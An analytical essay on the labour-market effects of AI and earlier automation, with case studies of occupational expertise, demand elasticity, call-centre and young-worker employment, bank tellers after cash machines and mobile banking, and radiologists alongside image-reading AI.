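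Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although exposure indices rank consultants as more exposed. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. Long-haul drivers mostly drive, while other people handle the logistics and loading, so reliable self-driving trucks could replace the whole job. A consultant does at least seven or eight tasks, including research, data analysis, presentations and looking after the client. An AI system that drafts the analysis and slides leaves the consultant more time for the client.

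This is a prediction about incentives, and it applies best where the job is that narrow. A driver who also secures the load, inspects the vehicle and deals with the customer has more residual tasks than a long-haul driver. A job can also become narrow without the people in it noticing. A reader commenting on Imas's post described a job with 20 tasks, 19 of which other companies have already learned to automate. A firm that had never invested in automation would then have to automate only the last one, and could replace the job almost overnight. The commenter advised office workers not to become complacent while they are growing more valuable.

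### Whether the expert tasks are the ones that go

The O-ring model treats all tasks as equally difficult, but in most jobs some tasks need years of training and others almost none. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that pay and employment depend on which of these tasks the machine takes over. In their model, a worker can do any task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it. Everyone in an occupation has to do all of its residual tasks, so the hardest one determines who can enter.

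If a machine takes over the expert tasks in a job, more people qualify for what is left, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on the difficult ones, for which fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Pay and employment move in opposite directions in this model because automation changes the supply of people who can do the job. Economists often expect them to move together, because a fall in demand for an occupation lowers both.

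Autor and Thompson start from two occupations that computers changed a great deal by taking over routine tasks, but with opposite results. Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions and compiling tables. Computers took over that work, and the clerks kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and were left largely with counting, stocking and weighing goods.

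| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The study tested the idea across 303 US occupations, using a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay. The measure was based on the words in official task descriptions. A word that is rare and appears mostly in one field suggests specialised knowledge. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times less common than "color". An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. The study then compared the government's task lists for 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. File clerks, for example, no longer punched data onto cards. To match tasks that were worded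 differently in the two lists, the study used a language model's numerical representations of meaning.

The results fit the theory. For each change in an occupation's tasks, the table shows the predicted change in wages and employment over the same decade.

| Change in the occupation | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

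An occupation's pay and employment both rise when it has more tasks, as in the models of Acemoglu and Restrepo. When its tasks require more expertise, pay rises but employment falls. The employment result comes mainly from tasks that occupations lost, since the estimates for added tasks are too imprecise to conclude much from.

These correlations could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson also used the fact that computers mostly took over routine tasks. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of the new ones. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks after 1977. The calculation predicted a rise for 173 occupations and a fall for 127. Wages grew faster in occupations with a larger predicted rise and more slowly in those with a larger predicted fall. The test had to leave out bank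 tellers because the classification counted all their 1977 tasks as routine.

The measure of expertise is crude. Managers' tasks score low because their descriptions are vague, such as "improve efficiency", while an old-fashioned word like "mop" can make simple work look expert. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after allowing for the type of occupation and the number of tasks. Autor and Thompson could not determine how much of the change in an occupation's pay came from changes in the pay of people who stayed and how much came from different people entering it.

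The theory is still useful for judging an AI agent because it focuses on the tasks the agent leaves behind. Software that codes and matches invoices leaves the wholesaler's clerk with the discrepancies, as has happened to accounting clerks since 1980. An agent that also traces the discrepancies, and leaves the clerk to bank the cash and post the bills, would make the job more like an inventory clerk's. More people could do it, and pay would tend to fall unless the firm added harder tasks. Current AI systems can do a good deal of expert work as well as routine work, so this second pattern may become more common than it was in these data.

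### Gains and losses within the same occupation

People in the same occupation have different strengths. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) study what happens to each worker when AI changes how much time people in a job spend on each task. They find that an occupation's average pay can rise while many of the people who worked in it before the change end up worse off.

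In a simplified example with invented figures, two clerks each earn $30 an hour in a job that is half paperwork and half dealing with customers. One produces $40 an hour at paperwork and $20 with customers, and the other the reverse. AI then takes over so much of the work that paperwork makes up only a fifth of the job. The paperwork specialist would now earn $24 an hour, so they leave for a different job at $26. The customer specialist now earns $36. A third person, who produces $42 an hour with customers but only $10 at paperwork, would have earned $26 in the old job and was earning $28 elsewhere. The new job pays this person $35.60, so they take it. Average pay in the occupation has risen from $30 to $35.80, but the paperwork specialist earns $4 an hour less than before.

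To find out how common such cases might be, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people are at tasks they rarely do separately. They inferred this from pay and job choices in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a long-running US survey. For example, software engineers and economists both write code, but economists also write papers. If someone has worked in both occupations, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O∗NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. Workers spend more than half their time on a single category in only 2% of occupations.

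They then combined these estimates with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues to project how language models will affect earnings. Average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, but largely because different people work in them. The biggest losers are office and administrative workers who chose their jobs because they were good at processing information. They move to their next-best occupation at lower pay. Their colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who had avoided these occupations because of the paperwork and now enter them.

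Freund and Mann ran the same exercise for industrial robots and found that occupational averages were a better guide to changes in individual pay. People differ more in their skill at the tasks that language models can take over than at those that robots can, so removing the former from a job changes individual pay by more. Two clerks with the same title and salary may therefore have very different prospects after their firm deploys an agent.

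These are projections from a model, not observed changes in pay. The exposure scores date from 2023, and current AI can do more of the customer-facing and coordinating work that the model leaves to people. The model also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out the effect of falling prices on headcount.

### How demand turns productivity into headcount

If each worker produces more, the firm needs fewer workers for the same output. It needs more workers than before only if sales grow faster than output per worker. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs.

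With falling prices, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose output per worker is multiplied by g, labour is the only cost, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. The price is then divided by g, and a constant elasticity of ε (epsilon) multiplies sales by g to the power of ε. Dividing by g gives the number of workers:

new headcount = old headcount × g^(ε − 1)

For a firm with ten workers whose productivity doubles, so that the price halves, this gives:

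| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 7.1 |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 14.1 |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 20 |

Headcount falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. In Amodei's example, AI does 90% of the job, which makes each worker ten times as productive if the AI is free. Customers then have to buy ten times as much for everyone to keep working full-time on the other 10%. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy about three times as much, and a firm with ten workers would need only about three of them.

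The elasticity threshold of 1 holds only if labour is the whole cost. If wages are 40% of costs and productivity doubles, the total cost falls by just 20%. To keep headcount unchanged, a 20% price cut would have to double sales, which requires an elasticity of about 3.1. If the firm keeps part of the saving as profit, the price falls less and the required elasticity is higher. Automating part of a job is therefore more likely to reduce headcount than the usual rule suggests in businesses where most of the cost is rent, materials or computing.

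A company that cuts its prices before its competitors do can take their customers, so its sales may be very elastic even if the overall market hardly grows. The company might then hire more people while the industry employs fewer. It loses that advantage once every competitor uses the same AI.

Customers respond to quality as well as price. In the O-ring model, the gain from partial automation is a better product, and Gans notes that a better service may attract people who previously went without it. The formula leaves out this response to quality, so it could understate employment where the focus effect is strong.

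Demand may also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to the higher expertise that the job came to require, and their model assumes an elasticity above 1 for every occupation. But they acknowledge that clerks may have become so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The difference matters for a clerk today. If expertise was the constraint, training more people would have created more jobs, but if demand was the constraint, those people would have competed for the same work.

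### Call centres and young workers

Call centres are a good place to look for these effects because AI systems can now answer many routine queries. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call-centre employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The workforce-data company has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. This small but persistent decline would fit a market in which lower costs do not bring many more calls.

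In the Philippines, however, the wider outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people and had revenues of $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures do not directly contradict Revelio's, because they also cover information technology and other business services, and because one country can gain work while the world total falls. AI may even help to move the work. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI helps Filipino staff serve customers who used to call an office in their own country, employment in the Philippines could grow for a time even though each call needs less labour.

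In the most discussed study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to that of less exposed workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and pay changed little.

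A revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* appeared in August 2026. According to a summary by 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, the employment gap between young workers in highly exposed occupations and those of the same age in less exposed ones grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The study found no widespread replacement of workers across the economy.

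The 19% gap measures how far these young people's employment has fallen behind that of their less exposed peers, compared with earlier trends. It does not mean that 19% of them have lost their jobs to AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in the ADP records than in some national surveys, and the results have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model once the researchers control for each firm's overall hiring. The researchers therefore describe the pattern without claiming that AI caused it.

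The pattern would make sense if AI mostly takes over the simpler tasks that firms used to give to beginners. The residual tasks would then need more experience, so fewer young people would qualify, as in Autor and Thompson's model. But that model also predicts higher pay for those who still have the jobs, and pay has changed little in the payroll data. Firms that expect better AI soon might also hire fewer junior workers who need years of training, even where the tasks have not yet changed.

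Unemployment figures look less worrying. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. The unemployment rate of recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026.

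Both studies could be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the gap in the payroll data but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also study only graduates, while the payroll study covers everyone aged 22 to 25. To tell whether AI is causing the gap, researchers would need to know which tasks firms had given to AI, and whether those firms cut junior hiring more than similar firms that had not given tasks to AI.

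## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Cash machines took over much of what American bank tellers did at the counter, yet the number of tellers held up for more than 30 years. Mobile banking then let customers do most of their banking without visiting a branch, and the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since 2011. Economists and politicians often cite the effect of cash machines as evidence that automation need not destroy jobs, without mentioning the decline that came with mobile banking.

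### Fewer tellers in each branch, but more branches

Before cash machines, a customer who wanted to withdraw money, pay in a cheque or check a balance had to see a teller. Citibank began installing the machines on a large scale in 1977. Many customers at first preferred to queue for a teller, but a transaction cost 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, according to David Oks's *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). The United States had about 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000.

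The economist James Bessen worked out what this did to tellers in *Learning by Doing* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by about 43%. Multiplying the two changes gives the effect on the total number of tellers in those branches:

(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

Urban branches therefore had only about 7% fewer tellers in total, even though each branch had a third fewer. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep the total unchanged. Nationally, the number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to *Employed full time*, a FRED data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

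Cash machines took over dispensing cash, accepting deposits and reporting balances. Tellers still handled less common transactions and talked with customers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists among their duties preparing money orders, exchanging foreign currency, answering questions about accounts, and counting the cash drawer at the start and end of each shift. In a passage that Oks quotes, Autor writes that banks came to value tellers as salespeople who could interest customers in credit cards, loans and investments.

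This looks like the focus effect, since tellers had more time for work that machines could not do. But Bessen's figures are counts of tellers and branches, so they do not show whether customers got better service. The change in the job was also limited, since tellers mostly refer interested customers to someone else and still need only a high school diploma and short training.

### How far cash machines explain the new branches

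Cash machines could have saved tellers' jobs only if the lower cost of a branch led banks to open more branches. This is hard to establish because the law changed in the same period. American law had long restricted where banks could open branches, and a 1994 act relaxed the rules on branching across state lines. *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) reports that the number of branches had been rising since 1929 and rose faster in the 1990s because of this change. Autor also mentions deregulation as a cause of the growth.

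National figures cannot show how much each of the two causes contributed, and the split makes a large difference. The table starts from 100 tellers in urban branches in 1988 and assumes that each branch would have kept its 20 tellers without cash machines.

| Branch growth that would have happened anyway | Tellers in 2004 without cash machines | Tellers in 2004 with them | Effect of cash machines |
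|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 93 | −7% |
| 20% | 120 | 93 | −23% |
| 43% | 143 | 93 | −35% |

In the first row, cheaper branches account for all the growth, as in the popular version of the story. In the last row, deregulation accounts for all of it, and cash machines eliminated more than a third of the teller jobs that would otherwise have existed. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The new branches may also have been smaller for reasons unrelated to the machines, and if so, the machines account for less of the fall from 20 tellers per branch to 13.

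States relaxed their branching rules to different degrees and at different times, so researchers could compare states where cash machines spread at a similar pace but banks had different freedom to open branches. Without such a comparison, Bessen's figures show that employment can survive the automation of a job's main task, but not that automation was why it survived.

### The fall in teller numbers since 2010

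Teller employment was already falling when Bessen's book came out. Estimates of how many tellers are left differ because some count only full-time workers. Oks reports a fall from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, which matches the full-time series on FRED. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers, and that count includes part-time tellers.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers only |
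|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2016 | – | 235,000 |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The figures for all tellers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, its May 2023 survey, and its latest employment projections. The figures for full-time tellers come from a survey of households, which is less precise for a small occupation. From 2011 to 2023, the number of all tellers fell by 37% and the number of full-time tellers by 42%, so the two series broadly agree. The fall of a half that Oks reports is larger partly because it starts in 2010, and the number of full-time tellers fell by 15% between 2010 and 2011.

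Part-time work probably does not explain the whole gap between the columns. In 2023, the count of full-time tellers was less than half the employers' total, yet the bureau says most tellers work full-time. The two surveys may also classify different workers as tellers.

In both series, the decline appears to have paused since 2023, although the 2025 figure for all tellers comes from a different programme than the earlier ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to resume, with 294,500 tellers in 2035, or 13% fewer than in 2025. The Bureau expects this because customers who bank online visit branches less, and because newer machines let each teller serve more people, for example by video from another location.

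Tellers' median pay rose faster than inflation, from $24,590 in 2011 to $43,030 in 2025. Anyone who looked only at pay would have missed the loss of more than a third of the jobs.

### Mobile banking and the residual tasks

Oks attributes the decline to the smartphone. Cash machines had spread across the country well before 2010, so they could have caused it only after a long delay. The financial crisis is also a poor explanation, because full-time employment was almost the same in 2010 as in 2007, and the later decline continued after the banks had recovered.

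In Oks's account, cash machines took over some of tellers' tasks but left the branch at the centre of banking, because customers still went there for anything the machine could not do. A banking app lets customers check balances, pay in cheques and manage their accounts from anywhere, so many have little reason to visit a branch.

Mobile banking reduced the need for tellers' remaining tasks without performing them, because fewer customers came to the branch. A bank only needs someone to count a cash drawer if customers come to the counter. Tellers also lost the chance to mention a credit card to someone depositing a cheque once that customer could deposit it by phone. Oks concludes that a technology has its greatest effect when people reorganise an activity around it, and a smaller one when it replaces tasks within the old arrangement.

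Branch numbers partly support this. Oks reports that the number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009, mostly in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to adopt digital banking early. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

Closures explain only part of the lost jobs, however. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, found that the total number of US branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. If it fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2023, while the number of tellers fell by 37%, then the average remaining branch also lost about a fifth of its tellers:

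0.63 / 0.80 ≈ 0.79

Fewer visits could explain both changes, since a quieter branch needs fewer tellers. But better cash machines could also have reduced the number of staff at each branch, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to do so in future.

Adams and Sherlund also found that most people still have a branch nearby. The average distance to the nearest one rose by only 0.02 to 0.28 miles, depending on population density. Many of the branches that banks closed seem to have had another close by. Oks's claim that mobile banking removed any real reason to have branches is therefore too strong, at least so far.

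### Other reasons why banks close branches

Keil and Ongena compared technology with two other possible causes of branch closures, bank fragility and mergers. They used data on US branches over the 26 years ending in 2020, and measured each bank's attention to technology by counting references to it in the bank's annual filings. About 3.3% of branches closed in an average year. The table shows how much more likely a closure was in each case.

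| Comparison | Increase in the likelihood of closure |
|---|---|
| Many references to technology instead of few | 29% |
| Many bad loans instead of few | 30% |
| Bank recently involved in a merger | 21% |
| Bank recently acquired by another | more than 120% |
| Merging banks' branch networks overlapped | 215% |

"Many" and "few" here mean the 90th and 10th percentiles. Keil and Ongena conclude that no single factor explains the decline. Large banks tended to close branches as they adopted technology, while small banks closed them when they were in trouble or merging. Closures were more closely linked to technology for processing information inside the bank than to technology for customers, such as online banking.

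That last result seems to count against Oks, but the test is not strong. A bank that is expanding in every way can both mention online banking often and open branches. In the strictest version of the analysis, the link between technology and closures is no longer statistically significant, while the links with bad loans and mergers remain. But that version removes the effects of anything that affected all banks in the same year, such as the spread of smartphones across the country. Keil and Ongena also caution that they cannot establish causes.

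*The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) looks at how much a branch earns from its deposits. Suppose a branch holds $50 million in deposits and costs $600,000 a year to run. If the bank can earn 4% on the money and its customers accept 1%, it makes $1.5 million a year before running costs. If customers would move their savings unless the bank paid them 3.5%, it makes only $250,000, and the branch loses money.

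The study covers 2001 to 2023 and finds more closures in areas where customers are sensitive to interest rates. These customers tend to be financially sophisticated and are more likely to bank digitally. The effect was strongest among large banks, and local lending played little part. In *The Decline of Branch Banking*, a presentation of the same research, Narayanan and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation fall in the value of deposits to the bank explains a quarter of the decline in branches during the pandemic. Areas with rate-sensitive customers also had more openings, because new entrants can attract customers who are willing to move. The pattern therefore partly reflects banks replacing each other's branches.

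Apps also shifted deposits between banks. Charlotte Haendler recorded when each US bank first offered an app, and found that small community banks that were slow to offer one lost deposits to larger banks with better digital services, according to SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025).

These explanations overlap. Banking apps make it easier for customers to move money, which lowers the profit on deposits and gives banks a reason to close branches. A merged bank can close one of two neighbouring branches more easily if customers already use the app. Mobile banking is therefore a plausible main cause of the long decline, with mergers and bad loans helping to determine which branches closed and when. None of these studies estimates how many teller jobs mobile banking eliminated.

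The case shows that redesigning a service can remove tasks that no machine has learned to do. Exposure scores do not capture this. The clerk's task of banking cash and cheques scored zero, but it disappears if all the wholesaler's customers switch to bank transfers. The clerk could also spend less time tracing discrepancies, because fewer invoices will be wrong if the wholesaler's agent and the supplier's agent agree on quantities and prices before the goods leave the warehouse. To judge which of the tasks left to people will last, a firm should therefore ask why each one exists, as well as whether an agent could do it.

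### What bank staff did with the time an app saved

Even where the branch stays open, staff may not use the time they save as the bank intends. *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Sadun, 2026), presented at a conference in July, studies a large Latin American bank that automated routine transactions with an app and laid no one off. More than two years later, the bank changed how it evaluated staff. According to the public abstract, the app raised output per worker by roughly 20%, but workers moved towards complex tasks only after the evaluations changed.

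The details come from a January 2026 draft by Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, which is marked preliminary. The bank has more than 10,000 workers and about 3 million customers. The study follows account managers, who sell financial products in the branches, and not tellers. It counts "trades", such as opening an account or granting a loan, and divides them into three groups:

- simple trades, such as basic accounts and consumer loans
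- complex trades, such as mortgages and investments
- loans to small and medium-sized businesses, which require staff to find local firms, get to know the owners and judge their finances.

The app arrived in June 2018 and covered only simple products. It automated steps such as checking a customer's identity, which made these trades much faster. Because it reached branches at different times, the researchers could compare those already using it with those that were not. Every branch had the app within four months, so this comparison covers only a short period. Estimates for later weeks rely more heavily on the statistical model.

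Account managers completed more trades, mostly with new customers, while hiring and departures stayed flat. The size of the gain is uncertain, with estimates in the draft ranging from about 10% to 20% depending on the table. One estimate for the app is identical to one for the later change in evaluation (11.3 percentage points, with the same number of observations), which may be a copying error.

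The mix of work moved towards simple trades. The draft describes complex trades as flat, although some of its tables show them rising by less than simple ones. Either way, account managers did not turn to the harder work that the bank had hoped they would do, as the focus effect would suggest. Brandimarti and colleagues explain this by the way the bank scored its staff:

score = w₁ × simple trades + w₂ × complex trades + w₃ × business loans

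The weights, w, stayed the same when the app arrived. Suppose a simple trade takes an account manager an hour and earns 1 point, while a business loan takes five hours and earns 4. Simple trades then earn 1 point an hour and business loans earn 0.8. If the app halves the time for a simple trade, simple trades earn 2 points an hour, and the bank would have to give more than 10 points for a business loan for it to earn more per hour. In this example, automating the simple work makes staff less willing to do the complex work.

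In January 2021, the bank began to evaluate account managers mainly on business loans but left their pay scheme unchanged. By March 2023, the change had reached about 70% of branches. Staff responded by increasing business lending, which stayed higher, while their other complex work changed little.

The new criteria may not explain the whole increase. At the same time, the bank gave account managers formal responsibility for business loans, which previously only specialists could complete. Before 2021, account managers may have avoided this work because they weren't allowed to finish it. The study also dates the change at each branch from the first business loan by an account manager, so some increase at that moment is inevitable, and the lasting rise is better evidence than the initial jump.

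Brandimarti and colleagues also compared staff by how long they had worked at the bank, splitting them at the median. The table shows the estimated changes in log points. These are close to percentages for common trades, but not for business loans, which are rare.

| | Shorter-serving staff | Longer-serving staff |
|---|---|---|
| **After the app** | | |
| All trades | +25 | +11 |
| Simple trades | +26 | +14 |
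| Complex trades | +18 | +7 |
| **After the new criteria** | | |
| All trades | +15 | +7 |
| Simple trades | +16 | +9 |
| Complex trades, excluding business loans | +9 | −1 |
| Business loans | +5.9 | +5.4 |

Longer-serving staff gained less from the app. According to the abstract, they also adapted much more slowly to the new priorities, but in this table they increased business lending almost as much as their colleagues. Unlike newer staff, who did more of everything, they did not increase other complex trades. They may have had less spare time, because they already had established customers and routines. Pay rose clearly for newer staff but little or not at all for those who had been there longest.

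The abstract also says good managers helped staff move to complex work. The draft's main table gives little support for this, because the differences between good and other managers in complex trades and business loans are small and not statistically significant.

The study covers only one bank, and the promise of no layoffs makes the case unusual. But it shows that workers do not automatically shift freed time to other tasks. A firm that gives routine work to an AI agent faces the same problem. Suppose the wholesaler judges its clerk by the number of invoices processed each week. Once an agent does the coding and matching, the clerk can score well most easily by putting more invoices through the agent, even if discrepancies pile up. If the wholesaler wants the clerk to trace discrepancies, it has to count that work in the clerk's evaluation and give the clerk the authority to settle them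 with suppliers. It may also have to take other work away from clerks whose week is already full.

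## Radiologists and image-reading AI

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, have become the usual example of a profession that AI was supposed to eliminate but did not. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training new radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

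Ten years later, AI systems can read some kinds of scan as well as trained radiologists, or better, according to Knowable Magazine. Hinton was therefore largely right about the images, but he was wrong that new radiologists would not be needed. In 2025 he said he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI in future.

### Jobs, pay and products since the forecast

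The American figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez, Knowable Magazine and Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

| | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | About 10% more than ten years earlier | 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay | $520,000, up 48% since 2015 | 2025 | Works in Progress |
| Average pay | $571,000, up 9% in a year | 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
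| Open job postings | 7,469, including 1,470 open for over 60 days | May 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training places offered | 1,208, up 4% in a year | 2025 | Works in Progress |
| Cleared AI products for radiology | More than 700 | 2025 | Works in Progress |
| Cleared AI products for radiology | About 1,050 | Early 2026 | Knowable Magazine |

The two pay figures may come from successive rounds of the same survey, since a 9% rise would take $520,000 to about $567,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 2015 and 2025, so the 48% rise in pay was closer to 10% after inflation. The count of job postings comes from a recruitment platform, which benefits from talk of a shortage. Training takes five or six years, so the places offered in 2025 reflect hospitals' expected needs in the 2030s.

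These figures show that the profession grew, but they are weak evidence of how AI affects it. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI. In a 2025 survey, 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. So for most of the decade, hospitals could use AI to read images but seldom relied on it.

### The tasks in a radiologist's job

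When a doctor requests a scan, a radiologist may review the request and change the type of scan or the machine's settings. The radiologist then reads the images, compares them with the patient's earlier scans and medical history, and writes a report. A radiologist signs the report and takes legal responsibility for it. Radiologists also answer other doctors' questions about what the findings mean and what to do next. Some perform procedures, such as guiding a needle to a tumour, and many teach.

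AI products mostly help with reading images. Some also move urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list or draft part of the report. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, co-founded Rad AI. Its software writes the conclusions of a report and, according to the company, saves radiologists close to an hour a shift.

The amount a firm can save by automating image reading depends on how much of a radiologist's day it takes. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that reading took 36% of their time, according to Works in Progress. A reader of the article objected that the total time included meals and personal time, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists never do. The share is probably higher for radiologists who mainly read scans.

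If reading takes a share s of the working day and AI takes over all of it, each radiologist can handle 1 / (1 − s) times as many patients:

| Share of the day spent reading | Patients per radiologist |
|---|---|
| 36% | 1.6 times as many |
| 60% | 2.5 times as many |
| 90% | 10 times as many |

Demand has to grow by the same factor to keep every radiologist employed. At a reading share of 36%, a hospital would need 56% more patients, which is a lot but could happen over a decade or two. iKang, the Chinese check-up chain, cut its radiologists from 400 to 160, so each now covers 2.5 times as large a share of the company's work. That would match a reading share of 60% if the number of check-ups stayed the same, although centralising the reading also saved labour.

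### Why hospitals still want more radiologists

Most AI products on sale in 2025 looked for one finding in one kind of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist who wanted help with a full day's work would have had to switch between dozens of them. About 60% of the products were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. These figures are good evidence of what hospitals could buy, but they understate what AI can do. Products on sale lag behind the best systems because a company that retrains its model needs new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

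AI can also do worse in a new hospital than in the one that supplied its training data, because scanners, patients and the way staff record cases differ. Works in Progress reports drops of as much as 20 percentage points. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. The evidence that performance can drop is strong, and a hospital can measure the drop by testing a product on its own scans before using it.

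The third reason is that the number of scans is rising. Radiology case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, much faster than the number of radiologists. Cheaper and faster scanning can increase demand, as it may have done when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress reports that no radiologists were laid off.

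Whether 60% more scans means more jobs depends on which of those productivity figures was typical. If every radiologist had become 27% more productive, hospitals would have needed 26% more radiologists, but at 98% they would have needed 19% fewer. New scanners also arrived in those years, and since then the American population has aged and more people have gained health insurance. The growth in scanning is well documented, but it is unclear how much of it came from lower costs.

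Payment rules give hospitals another reason to keep a person reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Such rules can strongly influence hospitals. In 2001 Medicare began paying for computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Radiologists received $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms.

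Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare paid extra for use of the software until 2018, and adoption became widespread despite the poor results. This is reasonable evidence that payment determines which tools hospitals use.

Even if the payment rules changed, a licensed physician would still have to read the scan and sign the report, because the FDA allows most imaging AI only as an aid. Software that works without a physician must meet a much higher standard, including the ability to reject any scan it isn't fit to read. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one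 faulty program could harm many patients at once.

But a company can take on that liability itself. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes, to work without a physician. Its maker compensates clinics that followed the instructions for damages caused by the program's errors. This works partly because the task is narrow. The patient must be an adult who hasn't already been diagnosed with this eye damage, and the program has to reject poor photographs.

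Of these explanations, only the rising number of scans accounts for the growth in jobs. The others explain why AI has taken over so little of the work. Better models could quickly remove the first two obstacles, but removing the last two depends on insurers and legislators.

### What radiologists do with an AI's answer

As long as a radiologist has to sign the report, the simplest way to use AI is to show the radiologist its prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with the image alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. They estimated the probability of various medical conditions, and the researchers compared these estimates with the judgement of a panel of experts.

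The AI saw only the image, yet it was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident but reduced it when the AI was unsure. Radiologists also took longer when they had the predictions. Giving them the clinical history did improve their accuracy.

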